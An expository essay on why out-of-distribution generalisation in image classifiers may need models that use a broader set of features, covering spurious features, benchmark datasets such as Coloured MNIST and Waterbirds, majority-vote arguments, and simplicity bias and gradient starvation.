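# Why out-of-distribution generalisation may require models that use a broader set of features

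## Features, distribution shift and the test sets used to study them

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict correctly on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. Image classifiers often lack this ability. In the standard example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial image-tagging service labelled three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, the closest label was "mammal". The usual interpretation is that the model recognised cows largely by the grass behind them.

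Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment is better controlled. It uses 57,868 images from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from some of the cameras mislabelled 19% of animal images from those locations and 41% from new ones, although the region and the species were the same. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the other, so scenery was probably not the only thing that had changed.

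A feature is a function of the input that gives a number a model can use to predict the label. For a picture, one feature might measure how much of the image is green, and another how closely an outline matches a cow's body. A representation, written Φ, is the set of features a network computes, which researchers usually read from its second-to-last layer. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the model is f(x) = w·Φ(x).

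Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why it makes sense to judge Φ by what a linear layer can do with it rather than by how much information it holds. A function that passes the raw pixels through unchanged loses no information, but it leaves all of the recognition to the last layer. The information has to be in a form that layer can use. The standard way to check this is with a linear probe, which involves freezing Φ, training a new linear classifier on top, and measuring how well it predicts.

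Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. An invariant feature keeps the same relation to the label across all the distributions under consideration. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but may stop doing so elsewhere. Whether a feature is invariant or spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used. For example, greenness is a useful feature for a model that will only be used on a farm where cows are always photographed on grass.

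A spurious feature can be strongly predictive. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with two inputs, X₁, which is a cause of the target Y, and X₂, which is an effect of it. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares fit on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever the value of σ². A fit on both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, these weights are 0.09 and 0.91, so nearly all the weight goes to the feature whose relation to the target depends on the setting. If X₂ then stops tracking Y, the predictions become inaccurate.

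### Ordinary training and OOD objectives

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training data, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. If a model correctly labels a cow in a photo, the loss for that prediction is the same whether the model relied on the cow or on the grass around it.

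Coloured MNIST, a synthetic task from the same paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, gives a quantitative example of this. It uses the handwritten digits of MNIST, labelled by whether the digit is in 0–4 or 5–9, with a random quarter of the labels flipped. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every set. Each image is coloured red or green so that the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. Colour is thus right about 85% of the time in training. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% of random guessing. Learning both features would not have been enough to prevent this. When shape and colour disagree in the training data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so a model that combined the two optimally for those data would always predict the label that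 colour indicates.

An OOD objective is a training loss that favours invariant features by comparing several training environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Its practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in some environment. V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises the variance of the loss across environments.

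Coloured MNIST suits methods that even out losses across training sets, because a model that uses colour errs on 20% of one training set and 10% of the other, while a model that uses shape errs on 25% of each. Evening out the losses therefore raises training error, as happened with IRM, which reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. A model trained on grey images, which cannot use colour, reached 73.0% at test.

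Theorists often use an even simpler version. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on a model of this kind.

### Three meanings of "using more features"

The formula f(x) = w·Φ(x) helps to separate three proposals that are easy to run together.

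One approach is to compute more features, so that Φ contains the cow's outline, hide and horns as well as the greenness of the field. A representation is called rich if it contains more of the data's predictive features than one ordinary training run would learn. A richer representation does not change predictions by itself. If the last layer gives the outline a weight near zero, the model will still fail to recognise the cow on the beach.

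Another approach is to give weight to more of the features that Φ already contains. This changes only w and can take little compute. For example, one can retrain the last layer on pictures of cows standing on many kinds of ground. This does not help a network that never computed the cow's outline.

The remaining proposal is to combine models that rely on different features. An ensemble averages the models' outputs, whereas weight averaging takes the mean of their parameters to form a single model. The distinction between ensembles and the other proposals is partly a matter of description, because the average of w₁·Φ₁(x) and w₂·Φ₂(x) equals the output of a single model with both sets of features and each weight halved. This equivalence does not hold in general for weight averaging, because averaging the parameters of the earlier layers changes the features themselves.

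"Feature diversity" can mean the number of distinct, non-redundant predictive features that a model computes or the number that it uses, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Chen and colleagues argue that ERM learns invariant features alongside spurious ones. Where that holds, a failure on the beach may be due more to w than to Φ.

### Shortcut learning and ensembles

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network easily classifies new images with the same layout, but its accuracy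 falls to chance when the positions change. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have solved the original task, so a test with the original layout cannot show which of them the network uses.

The paper also cites a practical case in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

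Geirhos and colleagues connect this to older observations in animal psychology, where it is called unintended cue learning. In one example, the "blocking effect", an animal that already associates a flash of light with food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food equally well. Neural networks similarly tend to rely on the simplest predictive features, which is known as simplicity bias. Geirhos and colleagues also note that a model generalises under a shift only if the features it selected are still present afterwards. The case for selecting more features starts from this observation.

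Earlier work on ensembles, which Zhang and Bottou trace to a 2000 paper by Thomas Dietterich, held that an ensemble needs diverse members to generalise well, because averaging does little for models that all make the same mistakes. Practitioners therefore varied the training data, settings or architecture between members. This argument was about accuracy on ordinary test data. The newer claim is that diversity matters more when the distribution changes, because features that are redundant in training may not be redundant after the change.

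### The recurring test sets

The same few test sets recur in this literature, and they differ in how much researchers know about the spurious feature. Experimenters deliberately added it to Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds. In Camelyon17, researchers have a strong candidate for it. For the ImageNet variants, which test classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, researchers have to infer it from the classifiers' errors.

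| Test set | What predicts the label in training | What changes at test |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digit shape (75% of images) and colour (80–90%) | Colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images |
| Waterbirds | The bird, and a background that matches its type in 95% of images | Each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Cell shape and stain colour, at three hospitals | A new hospital, with its own staining and patients |
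| ImageNetV2 | Any mix of shape, texture and background in ImageNet photographs | New photographs, collected by the original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | As for ImageNetV2 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | As for ImageNetV2 | Hand-drawn sketches |
| ImageNet-A | As for ImageNetV2 | Natural images that several strong models got wrong |
| ObjectNet | As for ImageNetV2 | Controlled variation in background, rotation and viewpoint |

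*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds from one set of photographs onto land or water scenes from another. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that used only the background could classify 95% of the training images correctly and still get all 56 of these wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird type and background. ERM scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group after full training, but 93.8% and 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data, so an ERM baseline on Waterbirds is hard to interpret without the training details. The dataset also contained labelling errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with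 Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels.

In Camelyon17, a model sees a small patch of lymph-node tissue and predicts whether its centre contains tumour. The version in common use belongs to *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the 302,436 training patches come from 30 slides at three hospitals and the 85,054 test patches from 10 slides at another. Stain colour is the suspected spurious feature. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) uses colour histograms of the training patches to show that a simple threshold on average colour could help to predict the label. The same paper points out that the mix of cancer stages differs between hospitals, so the appearance of the cells, which a model ought to use, shifts as well.

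Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy for ERM on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one. IRM did no better at the new hospital, at 64.2%, though results varied by six to eight points between repeated runs. The gap may overstate the effect of the shift, because the in-distribution patches come from the same slides as the training patches, which makes them easy to classify, and the new hospital's slides may be harder. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also reports a gap for a network trained by the same recipe, which scored 96.6% in-distribution, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two hospitals left out of training.

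ImageNetV2 has the mildest distribution shift of the ImageNet variants. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. A later analysis, cited by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, estimated that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical biases in the selection of the new images.

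Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R to remove the natural textures on which image classifiers rely heavily. It has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch has more than 50,000 drawings and covers all the ImageNet classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats its content as in effect a subset of ImageNet-R's, so success on one is not fully independent of success on the other. ImageNet-A contains images selected because existing models failed on them, so low scores for models of that generation partly reflect how the images were chosen. ObjectNet's makers controlled background, rotation and viewpoint, so researchers can separate the effects of the three.

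## Why a model that relies on one feature is fragile

The case for spreading a model's reliance over several features is older than deep learning. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, warned against giving too much weight to any single input, however informative it looks in training. A word such as "hurricane" may mark an email as spam for a while and then lose its value, and a camera may lose a few pixels to hardware faults. Whoever builds the spam filter or the face recogniser does not know in advance which words or pixels will fail. The argument runs as follows:

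1. Several features predict the label in the training data.
2. Nobody can tell from those data which of the features will stop predicting it in a new environment.
3. The features do not all fail together.
4. Therefore, a model that spreads its reliance over several features is less likely to fail than a model that relies on one.

Feature diversity in this section means the number of features a model uses.

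Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, provide some evidence that several features predict the label and that models relying on different features err on different inputs. They trained some image classifiers on edges alone, which preserve mostly shape, and others on small patches, which preserve mostly texture. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 100 labelled examples per class, an edge model reached 56.3% accuracy and a patch model 52.0%. The correlation between the two models' correct answers was 0.21, compared with 0.52 for two edge models trained from different random starting points. Combining an edge model with a patch model gave 61.4% accuracy, while combining two edge models gave 58.2%. However, the test images came from the training distribution, so these results do not show that shape would still predict the label if a change in distribution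 made texture unreliable, or the reverse.

Training data alone may not show which feature will fail. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a formal result that two causal models can produce the same training distribution even when different features are stable in each. For example, if grass appeared behind every cow in the training photographs and behind no other animal, the photographs would not show whether the cow's appearance or the grass was the stable feature.

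Training data from several environments can help, but may not be enough. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, in a linear model where some features vary between environments, IRM recovers exactly the invariant features if there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, IRM relies on varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. They expect complex data such as images to have far more varying dimensions than training environments.

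### A majority vote over features

Suppose that the label has two possible values, each feature predicts one of them, and the model outputs the majority prediction. In the new environment, each feature agrees with the label with probability q, independently of the others. With three features, the model is right if all three or exactly two agree with the label, so its probability of being right is q³ + 3q²(1 − q). If q = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. With five features, the probability is 0.837.

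The table shows how accuracy changes with the number of features, both in this case and under three less favourable assumptions.

| Features | q = 0.7, independent | q = 0.7, shared fate half the time | q = 0.4, independent | q = 1 in half of environments, 0.4 in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.352 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.768 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
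| 9 | 0.901 | 0.801 | 0.267 | 0.633 |

These differences may not be visible in training. If every feature agrees with the label on all the training data, a model that uses one feature has the same training accuracy as a model that uses nine.

The calculation is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, with features in place of jurors. If jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows, but if each is wrong more often than not, a single juror is the most accurate jury. The theorem therefore has to assume that each feature is more likely to be right than wrong, a premise the numbered argument omits.

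*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in trained networks. The experimenters added 32 coloured patches to images of the ten digits, and each patch's colour matched the digit in training. In one test, each patch had an 80% chance of taking a random colour, so it still matched the digit 28% of the time. A single network scored 49.3%, and an ensemble of 16 networks scored 64.9%. When all 32 patches shared one colour, leaving only one colour cue, the scores were 27.9% and 27.8%. The gain depended on having several cues that failed independently. But the experimenters built that independence into the data, so the result supports the arithmetic more than it supports any claim about natural images.

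### Where the argument breaks down

With q = 0.4, three features give an accuracy of 0.352, compared with 0.4 for one. Reliability falls below one half when a feature's relation to the label reverses, as colour's does in Coloured MNIST. The threshold of one half applies only to tasks with two labels. With three labels, three features with q = 0.4 give an accuracy of 0.424 if wrong votes split evenly between the other two labels and ties are broken at random. The coloured patches could help for the same reason, even though each matches the digit only 28% of the time.

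*CAFE* (2026) includes a practical case in which adding features hurt performance. It used Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks built from US census data, to test methods that generate new features. The shifts were from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. In two of the three shifts, GRFG, which selects features by their correlation with the target, did worse than a model that used only the original features. The result does not show whether the added features' relationship to the target had reversed or had only become noisy.

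Features can also fail together. Suppose that half the time the five features are all right with probability 0.7 and all wrong otherwise, and that the rest of the time they fail independently. Accuracy is then ½ × 0.837 + ½ × 0.700, or about 0.768, so the gain over a single feature is halved. Adding more features cannot raise accuracy above 0.85, because they don't help when all the features are right or wrong together.

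Several features can fail together when they share a cause. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) describes a fingerprint lock whose scanner has an oily smudge, which distorts every feature measured from that area. Research on juries has studied the same problem. Dietrich and List write in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the true state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Jurors who rely on the same evidence do not meet this condition. Features computed from the same photograph may not meet it either, since poor lighting or blur can affect many of them at once.

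Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The last column of the table gives one version of this for features. Every feature is always right in half of the new environments and right 40% of the time in the others. Each feature's average reliability is therefore 0.7, and within any one environment the features' errors are independent. Yet five features do worse than one, at 0.659, because voting cannot improve on perfect accuracy in the good environments and lowers accuracy in the bad ones. High average reliability is therefore not enough to make voting worthwhile.

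So far, every feature has been equally reliable. Suppose instead that one feature is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. A majority vote is then right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the 70% expected from picking one feature at random but worse than using the best one alone. Someone who knew these reliabilities would give the two weaker features so little weight that even together they could not outvote the best one. The argument for an equal vote therefore depends heavily on not knowing which feature is best.

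Adding features to an invariant one can greatly reduce accuracy if the added features' correlations with the label reverse. If a shape feature is right 75% of the time, as in Coloured MNIST, and two independent colour features are each right 10% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 14.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues' three-class theory of averaged models also contains a case in which adding a model with no invariant features lowers accuracy.

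*MiMu* (2025) reports a milder result for image classifiers trained on data with a background cue, a watermark cue or both. The classifier trained with only the background cue generalised worst, the one trained with only the watermark generalised best, and those trained with both fell in between. Training with both cues made the classifiers rely less on the background than training with the background cue alone.

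### Average-case and worst-case shift

Whether a model should spread its reliance over several features also depends on the goal. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual goals. Let Rᵉ(f) be the expected loss of model f in environment e. The average-case goal is to minimise the mean of Rᵉ(f) over environments drawn from a probability distribution Q. The worst-case goal is to minimise the largest Rᵉ(f) over all possible environments.

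The majority-vote argument applies to the average case. In the clearest example, each feature is either always right or always wrong in a new environment, and q is the probability that it is right. With q = 0.7, a model that uses one feature succeeds in 70% of environments and a model that uses five succeeds in 83.7%, but both have zero accuracy in their worst environment.

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) cites a proof that, in linear regression, any non-zero weight on a spurious feature allows an arbitrarily high loss in some environment. If a feature with weight w shifts by Δ, the prediction moves by wΔ, and Δ can be arbitrarily large. Spreading the weight over more features reduces the expected error when the features shift independently. If n features each have weight 1/n, and their shifts have mean zero and variance s², the shifts add s²/n to the expected squared prediction error,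 compared with s² for a single feature of weight 1. But an environment that shifts every feature by Δ still moves the prediction by Δ, however many features there are.

This explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Rosenfeld and colleagues aim to minimise worst-case risk, which means a model should ignore every feature that might change. Lin and colleagues instead study the probability that a model fails. They point out that worst-case theory cannot explain why averaging models works well in practice, since the averaged model still uses spurious features.

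Relying on several features gives a worst-case guarantee if only a limited number of them can fail. A majority vote of five features survives any two failures if the other three are right, whereas a model that uses one feature fails when that feature does. Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers against an adversary that could delete up to K features from each example. Without that limit, the adversary could delete every feature and leave nothing to classify. In a synthetic test with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, they deleted that feature with increasing probability. The error of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, rose steadily, while the error of their method with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

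Dekel and Shamir reached a similar view by studying an adversary that can remove only a limited set of features, with the limit based on their importance. They found that concentrating weight on a few features makes a classifier more vulnerable, and preferred dense classifiers that "hedge their bets". Their method therefore caps the size of each weight. Deleting a feature does less harm than reversing it, however, because a deleted feature has no effect on the prediction instead of pushing it towards the wrong label.

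Even where a bounded worst case makes sense, training for it may be too cautious. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) trained classifiers to perform well on average when features are randomly deleted, and used *Nightmare at Test Time* as its worst-case baseline. The average-case method was more robust on handwritten digits with missing pixels, but the test favoured it by deleting pixels at random, as its training had assumed.

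Eastwood and colleagues propose a goal between average and worst-case performance. They argue that a model with good average performance can still do badly in many environments, while worst-case training guards against outcomes that are unlikely in practice. Their method minimises the loss that a model stays below with probability α across environments. In the example where features work or fail for a whole environment, the five-feature model meets a requirement of perfect accuracy at α = 0.8, and the one-feature model does not. At α = 0.9, neither model meets it, and the vote would need nine features.

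Any choice of goal requires assumptions about which shifts will occur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that no algorithm can withstand every possible shift, and that theory is useful for stating and testing these assumptions. A majority vote relies on the assumptions that most features keep working in most environments and that their failures are at least partly independent.

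### Using many features or finding the right one

Another approach, which IRM attempts, is to find the invariant feature and use only that. This is clearly better if the other features will reverse. But it requires more knowledge, and a model can appear to use only the invariant feature when it does not. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a non-linear predictor can nearly minimise the IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on the training distribution, yet have close to zero accuracy when the varying features reverse.

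Simple rules for selecting features can also discard too many of them. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) identified 257 features whose values did not differ significantly between groups of people, and trained a stress detector on those alone. The detector generalised poorly to people with opioid use disorder when it was trained on a control group. This is only weak evidence against looking for invariant features, because a feature can have similar values in two groups but relate differently to stress in each.

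Removing suspect features one at a time can make a model rely more on those that remain. In a linear example from *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), dropping one of two spurious features raises the other's weight from 2/3 to 1. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes the same problem in neural networks, where correcting one shortcut can amplify another (the "Whac-a-Mole" effect).

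Even an invariant feature may not be enough on its own, because invariance does not imply high accuracy. If an invariant feature is right 75% of the time, two unreliable features are each right 70% of the time in new environments, and their errors are all independent, a majority vote of the three is right 80.5% of the time. The vote is the better choice for average accuracy, but a model that must withstand a reversal in how the other two features relate to the label should use only the invariant one. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) makes a theoretical case for using few features.

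## Why training stops at the easiest features

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour the easiest features, often keeps a model from using more than one feature, even when others predict the label equally well. However, according to several theories, the same bias also explains why large networks are accurate on ordinary test data.

Testing for simplicity bias requires a measure of simplicity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) judged a feature by the decision boundary that a classifier would need if it used that feature alone. The fewer pieces the boundary has, the simpler the feature. If every positive example has a value above zero and every negative example a value below it, the classifier needs only one threshold. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, it needs four.

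### A digit and a vehicle that both predict the label

Each image in MNIST-CIFAR, the paper's best-known dataset, joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image determines the label. The vehicle is the harder half, but networks can learn it. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

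To find out which half of the image a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from either class and left the vehicle in place. A network that used the vehicle at all would still do better than chance. They then randomised the vehicles and kept the digits. They measured AUC, which is how well the network's outputs separate the two classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.53 with random digits, and all four scored 1.00 with random vehicles. Randomising the vehicles also hardly changed the networks' confidence, so a 0 paired with a truck produced much the same output as a 0 paired with a car. The results were the same for other pairs of digits, and for planes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

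These were convolutional networks from before 2020, but the result also holds for a newer architecture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, repeated the test with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Its accuracy was 99.85% on ordinary test images. It fell to 48.05% when the digits were random and stayed at 99.85% when the vehicles were random.

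The test measures feature diversity as the number of features a model uses. A linear probe would be needed to find out whether the network's representation also contains the vehicle. MNIST-CIFAR is also an extreme case, because the digit always predicts the label correctly in training, so using the vehicle as well would not improve training accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. Each example had 50 numerical features. One could predict 95% of labels using a single threshold. Each of the other 49 could predict every label, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between classes. Networks trained without the simple feature reached about 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it reached only about 95%, and randomising it reduced their accuracy to chance. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even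 on data from the training distribution.

### Remedies that failed

In that experiment, Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and none stopped the networks from relying on the noisy simple feature. On related synthetic data, they also varied the optimiser, the activation function, the scale of the initial weights and the rate of dropout (switching off random units during training), but none of these changes helped.

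Ensembles helped only when several features were equally simple. Networks trained from different random starting points relied on different features when the data had many five-band features. Each reached about 75% accuracy, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When the data had one noisy simple feature and many complex ones, every network relied on the simple feature and made the same mistakes, so an ensemble of ten scored 75%, the same as a single network. Random starting points therefore don't reliably produce diverse networks, because they don't change which feature is easiest.

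Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to increase its loss, had a similar limit. Shah and colleagues used ten simple features with five bands each and ten complex features with seven, and gave the complex features wider gaps between bands to make them harder to disrupt. The trained networks withstood small alterations by combining several of the simple features, but randomising the complex ones still made no difference. When the alterations were large enough that withstanding them would have required the complex features too, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

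One intervention, training networks on the complex features first, partly worked. The networks still used those features to some extent after training on data that also contained a simple one. But when the experimenters mixed the pretrained weights with at least an equal share of random weights, the networks went back to using only the simple feature.

Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty favouring simple functions left the MNIST-CIFAR result unchanged, with 47.95% accuracy when the digits were random. But the same penalty improved results on natural images. When they fine-tuned two versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, the penalty raised average accuracy over five shifted ImageNet test sets from 44.0% to 45.3% for one version and from 53.7% to 55.3% for the other. The penalty applies to how sharply a network's output bends along a line between two inputs, not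 to how many features the network uses. Even so, the gains are evidence against any general claim that simpler functions do worse out-of-distribution.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for simplicity bias comes from the loss function. For a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the usual loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence in the correct label. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + e^m), so every weight's update on an example contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

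| Margin m | Probability given to the correct label | Factor 1/(1 + e^m) | Signal compared with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 1.9 times weaker |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 | 11 times weaker |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 75 times weaker |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 11,000 times weaker |

The factor does not depend on which feature produced the margin, so once the digit alone has brought an image to m = 5, the signal for learning the vehicle from that image is about 75 times weaker than at the start of training.

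The shrinking signal affects all features equally, so it preserves any lead a feature already has but cannot by itself explain why one feature comes to dominate. Suppose a linear model's weights start at zero, and two features with strengths s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1 are present in every example and always agree with the label. The margin is m = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. Each weight grows at a rate of sⱼ/(1 + e^m), so each feature's contribution to the margin grows at a rate of sⱼ²/(1 + e^m), and the contributions stay in the ratio 9 to 1. When m reaches 5, the strong feature contributes 4.5 and the weak feature 0.5. If the strong feature then reverses in a new environment, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 98%. If the model had been trained without the strong feature, it would have reached the same margin using the weak one, but more slowly.

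In this linear case, the weak feature always keeps a small share. In MNIST-CIFAR, however, the vehicle had no measurable influence, possibly because a deep network has to build such a feature from pixels over several layers, and most of the training signal is gone before it has finished doing so. Weight decay can also remove a feature that has become redundant.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones in the same class. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if increasing the first feature's strength lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are slightly coupled, meaning that some examples contain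 both. The proof covers two features and two classes, and treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation for very wide networks known as the neural tangent kernel regime.

They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units. The data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network learned an almost straight boundary and made little use of the second coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

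One remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, (λ/2)·f(x)². This discourages large margins, so a strong feature cannot drive the loss on an example close to zero, and the other features continue to receive a training signal. In the linearised theory, the penalty completely removes the coupling between features.

On Coloured MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without comparing training environments, close to IRM's 67.1% in the same experiments. The network had still learned colour. On blank coloured images, where colour pointed to the wrong label, it scored 9.4%, the same as with ordinary training. But its predictions from colour were much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. This lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. Every method was also tuned on the test environment,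 so the result shows that the penalty can change which features a network uses, but not that someone without test data could find the right setting.

A test closer to practical use involved distinguishing blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of face photographs in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings, tuned separately for each class. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also be useful, because it may protect the network from overfitting to weaker features if the dominant one works equally well at test time.

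### Dependence on a few directions

Gradient starvation describes the course of training. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe where training ends, and they define simplicity bias without first naming the features. Let P be a projection that keeps only a few of the many directions in the input space, and P⊥ the projection that keeps all the rest. A model f has the bias if it meets two conditions:

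- Its output on the mixed input Px₁ + P⊥x₂ is approximately its output on x₁, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂.
- A separate model trained only on P⊥x achieves high accuracy.

The first condition means that the model uses only the few directions in P, and the second means that it leaves useful information unused. Mixing two inputs resembles joining the digit from one MNIST-CIFAR image to the vehicle from another. However, the directions can be any combinations of pixels, so researchers can look for the bias in natural photographs. Morwani and colleagues report finding it in networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. They trained further models on what remained after projecting away the directions already in use.

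Their main theorem concerns a very wide network with one hidden layer. It assumes that the input's coordinates are independent within each class. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, and its value is at least 1 away from zero in every example. No other coordinate can separate them with a single threshold, but at least one does so perfectly with a more complicated boundary. Under some technical conditions, if training converges, the final network depends only on the single-threshold coordinate. This holds however many complex coordinates there are, which agrees with an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which a network relied on one simple feature rather than 249 complex ones.

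The proof relies on an earlier result that such training converges to the network with the largest possible minimum margin for a fixed total size of weights. Here "margin" means the margin in the network's output, y·f(x). Shah and colleagues argue that a large-margin classifier would use every feature, but they mean the distance an input must move to cross the decision boundary. The two claims don't conflict, because a network can maximise its output margin and still have a boundary very close to the data.

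The theorem does not extend to deeper networks, whose training is less well understood. It also requires a simple feature that is right on every training example, which is rare in practice.

### When the shortcut has exceptions

Exceptions, where the easy feature points to the wrong label, produce strong gradients. If a model relies on background and has a margin m of −5 on a waterbird photographed on land, the gradient factor 1/(1 + e^m) is 0.993, about 150 times its value at m = 5. A few exceptions can therefore supply much of the remaining gradient once the model has fitted the majority.

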